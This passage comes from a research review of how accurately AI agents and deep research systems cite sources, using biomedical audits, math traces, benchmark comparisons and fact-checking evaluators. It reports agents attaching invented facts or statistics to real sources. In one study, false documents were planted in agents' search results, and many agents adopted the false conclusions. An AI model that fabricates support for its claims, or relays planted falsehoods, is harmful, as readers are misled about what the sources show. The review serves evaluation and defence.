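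An error in the program that extracted claims had a larger effect. About 11% of the extracts were fragments of references with no claim in them, and the judges tended to mark these as unsupported. Jeong redid the extraction and had both models repeat the judgements, which produced the 15.9% and 10.6%. Some of the more detailed results seem to predate this correction. For example, Opus flagged 20.3% of trial registrations and 13.0% of PubMed records, which gives 13.4% overall rather than 10.6%. Agents may well misuse trial registrations more often, but those percentages are probably too high.

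Most of the judging relied on abstracts, and a paper can support a claim in a table or paragraph that its abstract leaves out. Jeong had 149 citations judged again using the full text, and 16.1% did not support the claim. That is somewhat reassuring, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 23%.

The human check is the weakest part of the evidence. An author who is not a medical expert read the titles and abstracts for 50 citations without seeing the models' verdicts. The author judged that 6 did not support the claim, while GLM-5.1 flagged 18 and Opus flagged 11. Both models had also flagged five of the six, including an environmental chemistry paper cited for a claim about myeloma, a blood cancer. But the models' overall agreement with the author was weak (κ = 0.29 for GLM-5.1 and 0.51 for Opus).

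Jeong offers two explanations. The models may flag borderline citations that are acceptable, or the human reader may have accepted papers on the right topic that do not establish the specific claim. Only specialists could determine which explanation is correct, and Jeong leaves a study involving them to future work.

Existence checks would still miss most errors even if the human reader was right every time and only 5 in 18 of GLM-5.1's flags were correct across the whole audit. There would then be about 205 unsupporting citations instead of 739, and an existence check would catch about one error in seven. The real share caught is probably lower, because the sample deliberately included many citations on which the judges disagreed, which makes their flags look less reliable than they are.

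No such estimate is possible for citations that only partly support a claim. GLM-5.1 puts 46.7% of the total in this group and Opus puts 28.1%. Jeong's main text gives the smaller figure beside a table that shows the larger. In a test of 25 partial cases, a stricter yes-or-no judgement reclassified 10 as unsupporting. The true rate of unsupporting citations could therefore be well above 15.9%, but the judges disagree too much about the size of the partial group to estimate how far above.

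The audit also leaves out citations from the strongest agents in the study. Jeong tested Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the hardest questions, where they passed the checklist on 37% to 67% of the full set, compared with 6% to 27% for the three audited agents. Better agents may well choose and copy their sources more accurately, so the audit's rates should not be applied to them.

### Reference answers with the wrong references

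Jeong also had a language model write reference ("gold") answers for 1,969 of the questions. Nearly all the PMIDs in them exist, but in an audit of about 360 of these citations, GLM-5.1 judged that about 74% did not support the claim. On a sample of 147, the figure was 72.8% with Opus and 73.5% with GLM-5.1. Both models judged from titles and abstracts, and no person reviewed the verdicts.

The cited PMIDs nearly always exist, but the papers rarely fit the claims. This pattern would be expected if the model reproduces PMIDs inaccurately, because so few of the numbers are unused that a wrong one usually belongs to another real paper. This explanation is untested.

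Developers often use model-written answers as the standard when they grade or train other models. If they treated these citations as correct, they would penalise an agent for finding a better source and reward an agent for repeating the wrong one. Jeong used the answers only as background for drafting the checklists.

### The 54% from mathematics

Jeong contrasts the 0.7% with a mathematics study, which Jeong misreads as finding that almost 54% of references were fabricated. In that study, *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave 90 research-level problems to each of eight open-weight models and examined the 720 resulting reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. They found at least one fabricated reference in 54.0% of the traces, but 17.6% of the references themselves were fabricated (3,492 of 19,864). The share of traces is higher because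 a trace counts if any of its references is fabricated, and the average trace mentions about 28.

A small language model picked out everything in the traces that resembled a reference. An AI agent then ran several web searches for each one to decide whether the work existed. Most of the fakes were invented titles and author attributions, such as "J. Winkelmann, On the holomorphic equivalence of the Koras–Russell cubic". This method may count some real works as fabricated because lecture notes and old proceedings can be hard to find online.

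The study compares four older models from 2025 with their successors from 2026.

| Older and newer model | References per trace | Fabricated per trace | Fabricated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V4-Pro | 4.9, then 57.8 | 0.5, then 11.6 | 10.2%, then 20.1% |
| Kimi K2, K2.6 | 1.9, then 60.0 | 0.1, then 8.3 | 5.3%, then 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5, then 36.7 | 1.4, then 7.7 | 21.5%, then 21.0% |
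| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3, then 32.7 | 4.5, then 4.8 | 22.2%, then 14.7% |

Son and colleagues stress that the newer models produced five times as many fabricated references per trace. But the newer models also mentioned 5.6 times as many references in total, so the fabricated share across all four pairs fell slightly, from about 19% to 17%.

Even with the correct figure, the mathematical rate is about 24 times the biomedical one. The most obvious reason is that Jeong's agents could search the internet, while the models in the mathematics study could not. Son and colleagues suspect that training with search tools taught the newer models to cite habitually, and that without those tools the models invent what they would otherwise have looked up. They present this as a hypothesis because the model generations differ in many other ways. GLM-5.1's biomedical results are consistent with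 search being important. About 15% of its identifiers did not exist, which is close to the mathematical rate, and most of the nonexistent ones were trial numbers it had given from memory.

The two studies also count different things. Jeong checked identifiers attached to claims in answers, whereas Son and colleagues included every work a model mentioned while thinking, many of which might never appear in an answer. An invented PMID, unlike an invented title, also usually matches a real paper, so some of what counts as fabrication in mathematics would appear in Jeong's audit as a real paper that does not support the claim. Given all these differences, the gap is poor evidence that biomedicine itself makes models less likely to invent sources.

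Son and colleagues checked only whether the cited works exist, so their results do not show that unsupporting citations are rare in mathematics. *QED* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that write proofs, reports citation errors in a "high percentage" of citations by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 when no separate program verified them. It gives no exact rate, but the errors included citations to real sources that did not contain the stated result, and a proof that relies on such a citation can look sound.

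### A judge that doctors tested

Jeong's audit did not compare its automated judge with medical experts, but an earlier project, SourceCheckup, did. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to decide whether a source supported a statement, and GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, the model agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

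SourceCheckup generates questions like those people post on medical forums, collects a chatbot's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements, and checks every statement against the sources given. The team ran it on five models with 1,200 questions, which produced over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), adds that independent assessments by doctors support the results.

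The qualitative finding matches Jeong's. *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarises it as showing that valid links did not ensure that the sources fully supported the answers, even when the models used retrieval. The same pattern recurs in web research reports. So the problem of real sources that do not fully support the answer also appears with different models, a different kind of question, and a judge that doctors had tested.

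The doctors' approval does not confirm Jeong's exact rates, though, because GPT-4 is a different judge from GLM-5.1, and patients' questions are easier to check than questions that researchers have not settled. The 88% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the sources were good. In Jeong's sample of 50, Opus gave the same verdict as the human reader on 43 citations, or 86%, but its κ was only 0.51 because most of that agreement came from the many citations that neither considered wrong.

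*When fluency outpaces provenance* adds a criterion beyond support, which is whether the source is adequate for its purpose, given its study design, age and population. None of these audits tests for adequacy, even though a small study can support the sentence that cites it and still be a poor basis for a treatment decision.

### How often human authors misquote

A pooled estimate found that human authors in medicine get 16.9% of quotations wrong in some way. That is close to GLM-5.1's 15.9% for the agents, but the two figures measure different things. The human figure includes small inaccuracies and secondary quotations, where an author cites a review for a finding from another paper. Jeong's judges could rate many of these as supported or partly supported.

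The better comparison is with major errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all. Baethge and Jergas put these at 8.0%, with a 95% interval from 6.4% to 10.0%. One of their examples resembles the vaccine citation. A paper stated that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mention the condition.

On this comparison, the agents did somewhat worse than human authors overall, with error rates of 10.6% or 15.9% depending on the judge. DeepSeek-V4, at 7.6% with Opus as the judge, was about as accurate as the human average, and GLM-5.1 was far worse under either judge. But human error rates vary so much between studies that Baethge and Jergas would expect a new study to find major error rates anywhere from 2% to 26%, a range that includes both overall rates for the agents. The human quotations also come mostly from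 articles that had passed peer review, while the agents' answers were unedited.

Human raters do not seem to judge support much more consistently than the models do. Seven of the 46 studies reported how well their raters agreed, and the average κ was 0.73, close to the 0.755 between GLM-5.1 and Opus. The low agreement with Jeong's single human reader is more concerning because higher agreement is possible on this task.

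The estimates of human error also depend on what the researchers count. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier meta-analysis, estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong and 11.9% seriously so. The fall to 16.9% comes from a change in method. Many of the underlying studies had divided their errors by the number of references, but authors quote the same reference about 1.6 times on average. When Baethge and Jergas adjusted for this, the studies from their earlier analysis gave an error rate of 17.0%. They found no improvement since the 1980s.

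Some of these errors damage a paper's argument. Baethge and Jergas cite a 2020 study that rated 21% of wrong quotations as highly important to the paper's message and only 5% as negligible.

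## Deep research reports: working links, relevant pages, unsupported facts

A deep research agent is an AI system that runs many web searches, reads the results and writes a long report with links to its sources. These links lead to public web pages, unlike the record numbers that Jeong's medical agents cited. The links usually work and the pages are usually on the right topic, but the pages often don't contain the facts they are cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with 14 models.

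### Three tests of each citation

The team, from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, gave each model a web search tool and asked it for cited reports. The 130 queries came from two public test sets, BrowseComp and the expert-written tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). A conventional program then split each report into sentences and paired them with the links. If a link came at the end of a passage, the program also assigned it to the uncited sentences before it.

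Each pair went through three tests. The link test checks that the page opens. In the relevance test, an LLM judge reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether it covers the sentence's topic. In the fact test, the judge compares the sentence's facts, numbers and dates with the page. The citation passes if the page supports them and fails if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves the judge uncertain.

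| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Facts supported | Unsupported citations with an on-topic page (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 63% |
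| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 79% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% | 59% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. For GPT-5.4, 52.3% of citations failed the fact test and 6.3% failed the relevance test. At most 6.3 of those 52.3 points can be off-topic citations, so at least 46.0 points, or 88% of the unsupported citations, had working links to relevant pages. A program that checked only links and topics would therefore catch at most 12% of GPT-5.4's unsupported citations and at most 37% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

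The easier tests are also a poor guide to which model to trust. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest relevance score of the 14 models but came tenth on the fact test.

### How strict the fact test is

A sentence with three facts probably fails here if the page lacks one of them, whereas Jeong's judges could call such a citation partly supporting. Counting those partial cases as failures would raise the failure rate in Jeong's audit to 38.7% or 62.6%, depending on the judge. Those rates are close to the 23% to 61% range for the closed models here, so much of the apparent difference between the two studies may come from how they treat partial support.

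The pairing rule may itself cause some failures. A model that puts a link at the end of a paragraph may intend it to support only the last sentence, but the program also tests the earlier sentences against that link. The 5,000-character limit, about 800 words, could also make a long page look off topic. The paper gives this limit only for the relevance test. If the fact test used the same shortened text, the judge would have missed any fact further down the page.

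Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they report no agreement rate. Automated checkers make mistakes on claims from deep research reports, and the best one in *DeepFact* (2026) was 83.4% accurate.

The failure rates are therefore probably too high, but the main finding would hold even after a large correction. If half of GPT-5.4's failed fact tests were the judge's mistakes, at least 76% of the remaining unsupported citations would still link to an on-topic page.

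The paper also seems to have tested fewer reports than 130 queries would produce. It gives the share of queries for which each model produced a properly cited report, and values such as 83.3% and 16.7% are impossible with 130 queries. All 14 values are multiples of one in 30, so each model probably answered 30 queries. The 51.4% that Pixtral Large, an open model, scored on the fact test would then be based on only five reports.

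The queries cover general topics, not only science, and the developers of the closed models have since released newer ones. Their scores are hard to predict, because newer versions did not consistently do better even within this test. Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5 on the fact test and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5.

### More searching, less support

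In another experiment, the team limited how many tool calls, such as web searches, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could make, and varied the limit from 2 to 150.

| Maximum tool calls | Facts supported, GPT-5.4 | Facts supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

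Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Opus. Relevance never dropped below 95% for GPT-5.4 or 92% for Opus, and the share of working links stayed similarly high, so neither of these easier tests would have revealed the drop in support.

Onweller and colleagues' explanation is information overload. They say a model that has to combine more pages is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. Their experiment does not test this against other explanations. A model limited to two searches may write a shorter report with simpler claims, and longer reports may contain more uncited sentences for the pairing rule to assign to a link.

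The paper does not report how many citations each percentage is based on, and the counts may be small. The Opus scores at 50 calls could come from as few as 49 citations, and its 80.0% at two calls could be four out of five. With counts that low, the decline for Opus could be due to chance. The decline for GPT-5.4 between 10 and 150 calls is harder to attribute to chance, because the reported percentages require at least 98 citations at 10 calls and 120 at 150.

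Even so, the 16.7% is best treated as a rough figure. The leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls in the main comparison, where GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%.

### Why other benchmarks give different scores

Du and colleagues reported much better results for four commercial agents in spring 2025. The share of citations that supported their statements was 90.2% for Perplexity Deep Research, 83.6% for Grok Deeper Search, 81.4% for Gemini Deep Research and 78.0% for OpenAI Deep Research. The later study drew some of its queries from the same benchmark, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

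The two studies select and judge citations differently. In DeepResearch Bench, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picks out the statements that carry a link, removes duplicates, and decides whether the linked page offers enough evidence for each statement. The benchmark has no program that extends a link to the sentences before it. It also tests finished commercial products, whereas Onweller and colleagues put each model into their own agent.

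Mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Flash do not seem to explain the high scores. On 100 citations that people had also judged, it matched 96% of their "support" verdicts and 92% of their "not support" verdicts. Correcting for those error rates would raise OpenAI's score only from 78.0% to about 79.5%.

A long report can contain many unsupported citations even when its citation accuracy is high. Gemini's reports averaged 111 supported citations at 81.4% accuracy, which implies roughly 25 unsupported ones per report. The same calculation gives about three for Perplexity.

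A link checker might have caught many of Gemini's failures. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that 18.5% of the links in Gemini's reports for this benchmark did not open. Most of the dead links had no archived copy and probably never existed. A link checker can remove nearly all such links, but the closed models of 2026 had few of them left, so it cannot catch most of their remaining failures.

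*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, gives "citation quality" scores of only 42% to 65%. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each of 100 tasks, averaging about 39 items, of which about five concern citing primary sources. An LLM judge marks each item as met or unmet. The scores therefore don't measure whether each citation supports its sentence. A report could lose marks for citing a news article that fully supports its sentence if the scheme asks for the original company filing.

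The scores also depend on how items are weighted. OpenAI's o3 agent scored 45.8% on citation quality when important items counted for more, and 60.4% when all items counted equally. Perplexity's own system ranked first on tasks adapted from Perplexity users' requests, so an independent group needs to confirm the ranking.

The results for Claude Opus show how little these measures agree. Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 23 points on the fact test, but scored 14 points lower on citation quality in *DRACO* (42.1% against 56.2%). In *DREAM* (2026), an agent running Opus 4.6 scored 58.15 for factuality but only 4.78 for "citation integrity", mainly because it rarely attributed its claims to particular sources.

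All these scores come from models released before the summer of 2026, and citation scores for the latest models are hard to find. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (October 2026) uses DeepResearch Bench's definition of citation accuracy, which allows a comparison with the 2025 agents. *DRBench Pro* (November 2026) warns that comparisons between benchmarks must account for differences in settings, model versions and definitions.

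### Where the errors enter

A support rate for the finished report does not show which component caused an error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through the three systems that led the open-source ranking of DeepResearch Bench in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, a searcher extracts or summarises web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the chapters.

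GPT-5 mini checks each sentence a component wrote against the material that component had received. A sentence that the material does not fully support counts as a hallucination. In the other errors, the sentence relies on material that had no citation, has no citation itself, or has only some of the citations it needs. The table shows the share of sampled output with any of these errors, or, for copied extracts, with missing context that changes the meaning.

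| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Errors are fairly rare when a component handles one page and common when it combines several. Information overload may explain this, but the components also run on different models. AI-Q uses a small model for its researcher and GPT-5.2 for its orchestrator, while TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout. Hirsch and colleagues did not test the same system with different models, so they cannot separate the effect of overload from the effect of the model.

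The team traced each faulty sentence in the final reports backwards through the system. In AI-Q, they attributed 84.7% of the errors to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher. This method probably overstates the orchestrator's share because it stops at the first component it reaches that made a mistake. When the researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled a claim, the error is counted only against the orchestrator.

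The kind of error also varied between systems. Hallucinations made up 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 11% in MS-Agent's and 95% in TrajectoryKit's, where the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Most of the other errors were missing or inadequate citations. A check that starts from the citations misses uncited sentences. On 50 tasks, 87.6% of AI-Q's citations supported their sentences, but only 64.5% of the sentences that needed citations had adequate ones.

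Some early errors pass through every later step unchanged. In a report on the US Space Force, AI-Q's searcher wrote that a new office would put its tracking data into joint databases, though none of the pages it was summarising mentioned this. The researcher repeated the claim and attached links to those pages. The orchestrator summarised the researcher's note accurately and kept the links, so the final report cited real articles about the right office for a plan that the searcher had invented.

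Rewriting can also make an error harder to find. In another case, the researcher invented a set of commands for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud service and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator rewrote them as a general remark about scheduled limits and kept the citation. A reader could have tested the false commands by running them, but the general remark contains much less to test.

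People and the automated method chose the same label for 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q (κ = 0.62), and agreed about as often on which input sentences supported the claim. This agreement is high enough to trust the large difference between copied extracts and researchers' notes, but not differences of a few points.

Hirsch and colleagues also tried two small changes to AI-Q on the 50 tasks.

| Version of AI-Q | Sentences with adequate citations | Citations that support their sentence |
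|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Orchestrator receives page extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Prompt forbids information without a citation | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Neither change reduced the reports' quality score. The standard errors are two to four points, so the improvements are plausible but not firmly established.

The prompt change seems to have replaced some errors with others. Sentences without any citation fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Given the overall error rates, this implies that they fell from about 14 to 3 per 100 sentences that needed a citation. But sentences that had incomplete citations or relied on uncited material seem to have risen from about 7 to 11 per 100. The estimate combines results from different samples, and the rise could be noise.

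### Accurate reports of false sources

When a model writes from retrieved sources, a program can check whether a sentence matches its source, but the source may still be false. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how agents handle false sources by planting documents among their search results. For each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, they used a model to generate a false conclusion and documents supporting it, and they confirmed by hand that every conclusion was false.

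One set of documents described a new setting in a chemistry program, Gaussian 23. The setting supposedly solved a problem in modelling catalysts, improved accuracy by at least 17.3% and was already used by 92% of research groups in the field. A report that repeated these claims and linked to one of the documents could pass the link, relevance and fact tests, because the linked page contains those claims.

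The team ran two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. None of the reports adopted the false conclusion when no documents were planted, but 54.7% did when one was available. Adding more documents raised the rate only slightly, to between 58% and 61% for two to five. These rates count only reports that endorsed the conclusion as their own, and the LLM judge agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of 300 reports.

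Timing had the largest effect. The share of reports that adopted the conclusion was 40.5% when the false documents appeared in the first search and 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. Presentation also mattered. The rate was 61.0% for documents in the style of a research paper and 37.5% for social media posts.

These are not error rates for ordinary use, because the experiment made a relevant falsehood available for every task, usually as a paper from a prestigious institution. Nobody knows how often a real search returns something comparable. Gemini Deep Research also adopted false conclusions in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three, but it received the documents through its local-sources feature instead of a web search, which may have made it more likely to rely on them.

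Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all judged false. Three of those models also ran the agents. When researching a question, they often used as evidence the same documents they had rejected when asked to check them.

Asking for verification helped only partly. In DeerFlow, between 60% and 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. An instruction to verify important claims reduced this to between 37% and 57%, and having another agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to between 20% and 58%. Combining the two measures worked best for two of the models, but with the third, Intern-S1-Pro, 62% of reports adopted the false conclusion, slightly more than with either measure alone. The checking agent searched the same documents as the original agent, so it could find the false source again and treat it as confirmation.

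## Automated fact checks that test one small claim at a time

The checking agent in Zhu and colleagues' experiment went through each report claim by claim. Researchers have used this method since 2023, when a system called FActScore first applied it to long texts. Because the method doesn't use the text's own citations, it can also check sentences that cite nothing.

### From a paragraph to a score

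FActScore splits a text into atomic claims, checks each one against passages retrieved from a collection such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the passages support. A text with 34 supported claims out of 40 scores 85%. Adding filler claims can therefore raise the score.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes two systems from 2024, SAFE and VeriScore, that changed the early steps. SAFE rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with the name of a drug. It then drops claims irrelevant to the question and searches Google for evidence on the rest. VeriScore's developers objected that the relevance step also removes claims worth checking. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm, which leaves out opinions and hypothetical statements. It reads the surrounding sentences as it extracts each claim, so it needs no separate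 rewriting step.

The models these systems first ran on are now obsolete, but researchers still use the procedures with newer ones. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) ran all three with GPT-5.4. Other researchers have changed the procedure itself. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks simple sentences whole and splits only complicated ones, because splitting can strip a claim of context it needs. The agent in *DeepFact* reads whole documents rather than the short extracts in search results, and it keeps searching until it has enough evidence or reaches its limit.

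### True statements in a misleading order

Because each claim gets its own verdict, the procedure ignores how the claims fit together. Consider an invented drug trial. Doctors enrol 40 patients with pneumonia. The fever subsides in 30 of them. The doctors then give all 40 a new drug, and a week later all 40 go home. Now suppose that an AI system summarises the trial like this:

> Doctors enrolled 40 patients with pneumonia. They gave all 40 a new drug. The fever subsided in 30 patients. All 40 went home.

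The trial's records support all four atomic claims in the summary, so it scores 100%. Yet most readers would conclude that the drug brought the fever down, even though the fever had subsided before anyone took the drug. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) uses the word "misleading" for such cases, where the content is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported.

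*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested whether automated evaluators detect this kind of reordering. Its test set, MontageLie, starts from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. For each summary, GPT-4o-mini listed the events in chronological order and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new text from the shuffled list, one event at a time, and was told that each event happened after the ones before it. It wrote four such texts per summary, with different amounts of reordering. In the version that should be easiest to detect, 80% to 90% of event pairs are in the wrong order, compared with 5% to 15% in the version that should be hardest.

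Two annotators checked 200 of the reordered texts. At every level of difficulty, at least 96% of the texts differed in meaning from the original summary, and at least 98% left the events themselves unchanged.

Each evaluator scored the texts against the original book or transcript. Zheng and colleagues report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen reordered one. Guessing would give 50%.

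| Evaluator | What it judges | AUC, average | AUC, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| ROUGE-2 | Overlap of word pairs | 54.7% | 54.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | Single sentences | 55.9% | 55.7% |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Whole text | 58.7% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | Whole text | 63.5% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 64.2% | 58.6% |
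| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims and order of events | 65.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore did no better than guessing because no step in it compares one claim with another. GPT-4o-mini did considerably better judging whole summaries than judging their atomic claims, so splitting the text discards information that the model could partly use.

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own evaluator. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as the number of hearts an octopus has, and checks both against the source. It then compares the order of the supported events in the summary with their order in the source:

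DoveScore = α · S_E · S_EO + (1 − α) · S_D

Here S_E is the share of events that the source supports, S_D is the same share for descriptive facts, α is the share of all facts that are events, and S_EO is the share of event pairs in the right order. In the invented trial, all four facts are events and the source supports them all, so α and S_E are both 1. Only one of the six event pairs, the drug and the fever, is in the wrong order, so S_EO is 5/6 and the summary scores 0.83 instead of 1.

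The formula gives every pair of events the same weight, so a harmless swap would lower the score as much as one that changes the story. This may be one reason DoveScore helps little on the hardest texts, where a few swaps change the story. On average, it beats FActScore by 14.8 points but beats GPT-4o-mini's reading of the whole text by only one point, and it falls slightly behind that reading at the hardest level. Most of DoveScore's gain comes from recovering what is lost when the text is split into separate claims.

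The test uses fiction, and a model wrote the reordered texts, so it cannot show how often scientific writing misleads in this way. The evaluators run on models from 2025 or earlier, and a current model might do much better with whole texts. But a better model would not help if it still received one claim at a time, unless a claim stated the order itself. For example, if the trial summary had said that the fever subsided after the patients took the drug, an atomic check could have found that claim false.

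Omissions can mislead in a similar way, and even DoveScore cannot detect them. If the summary kept the events in order but left out an untreated group that went home just as soon, every claim would be true, every pair would be in order, and the score would be 1. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of which facts survive discussions between AI models, found that the remaining facts can mislead when the discussion drops caveats or counterevidence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split into atoms.

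### Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims

Judging a single claim is easier, but an LLM judge can still accept an unsupported claim or reject a supported one. Only the first mistake lets an error through, so accuracy, which counts both, doesn't measure how many errors survive.

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the two mistakes separately. They tested five judges on 208 claim-passage pairs from SciFact, a collection of human-labeled scientific claims.

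| Judge | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 46% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 8% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 4% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 3% | 75% |

AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for this task, accepted almost half of the unsupported claims. DeBERTa-NLI accepted very few of them but rejected three quarters of the supported ones. This difference comes mostly from the models' acceptance thresholds. When the team varied the threshold, AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well, with AUCs of 87% to 90%.

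A judge's strictness has a large effect on published error rates. On the same AI-written answers, the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18% depending on the judge. The two judges in Jeong's biomedical audit differed less, at 10.6% and 15.9%.

A stricter threshold helps only if the developer sets it using realistic errors. Goo and colleagues set one for AttrScore-3B that caught 90% of mismatches between claims and unrelated passages from the right paper. The same threshold caught 37% of the claims that people had labelled unsupported in SciFact. The passages paired with those claims tend to be on the right topic, like most citations that fail to support a claim in practice.

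Newer models make both kinds of mistake too. In *Beyond fabrication*, Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether numbers in AI-written papers came from the right source. It accepted 95% of the correctly sourced claims, but also 19 of the 53 incorrectly sourced ones (36%). *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested open models on 152 scientific claims that the evidence contradicts. Qwen3 accepted 2 of them, Llama 3.1 accepted 32 and Mistral accepted 57. However, Qwen3 also answered "not enough evidence" for 289 of 858 supported claims. *RefVerifier* also tends to understate support. In a test on real manuscripts, it chose "partially supported" for 25 of 118 claims where the human annotator chose "supported".

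In *SciTrue*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared claims with tables and figures from papers in computer science and biomedicine. Each of 352 claims appeared twice, once with the original evidence and once with a slightly altered copy meant to refute the claim. A combination of three models accepted the claim both times in 65 pairs and rejected it both times in 31, so it wrongly accepted claims more often than it wrongly rejected them. Claude Fable 5, the best single model, was right both times in 74.4% of pairs.

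Fable 5 scored about 98% on the official test with help from Bao and colleagues' program, which used the rule that exactly one version of each claim is correct and so only had to pick the better of the two. A claim in a real paper has no altered version to compare it with. However, the 74.4% understates what the model can do, because some alterations swap the labels in a chart's legend, which leaves a consistent picture with no visible sign of tampering, and a few do not refute the claim.

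### Finding the evidence as well

All these tests supply the evidence, but a complete fact-checker has to find it, and early systems have the most trouble with this step when checking scientific claims. *DeepFact* ran several checkers on 621 sentences from deep research reports. The shares of accepted claims in the table are approximate, calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that *DeepFact* reports.

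| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE with GPT-4.1 | About 20% | 59% | Negligible |
| VeriScore with GPT-4.1 | About 23% | 63% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher with GPT-4.1 | About 78% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact's agent with GPT-4.1 | About 23% | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact's agent with GPT-5 | About 20% | 8% | – |

SAFE and VeriScore often reject true claims because the short extracts in their search results do not contain the evidence. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, makes the opposite error, accepting sources as evidence when they are merely on the same topic as the claim. DeepFact's agent is much more accurate than SAFE overall, but almost entirely because it rejects fewer true claims, and it accepts about as many unsupported claims as SAFE does.

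These figures may overstate how well DeepFact's agent performs, because experts revised the test's labels partly based on the agent's arguments. The researchers also wrote 120 of the unsupported claims themselves, about half of the total, so the mix of errors differs from that in ordinary reports.

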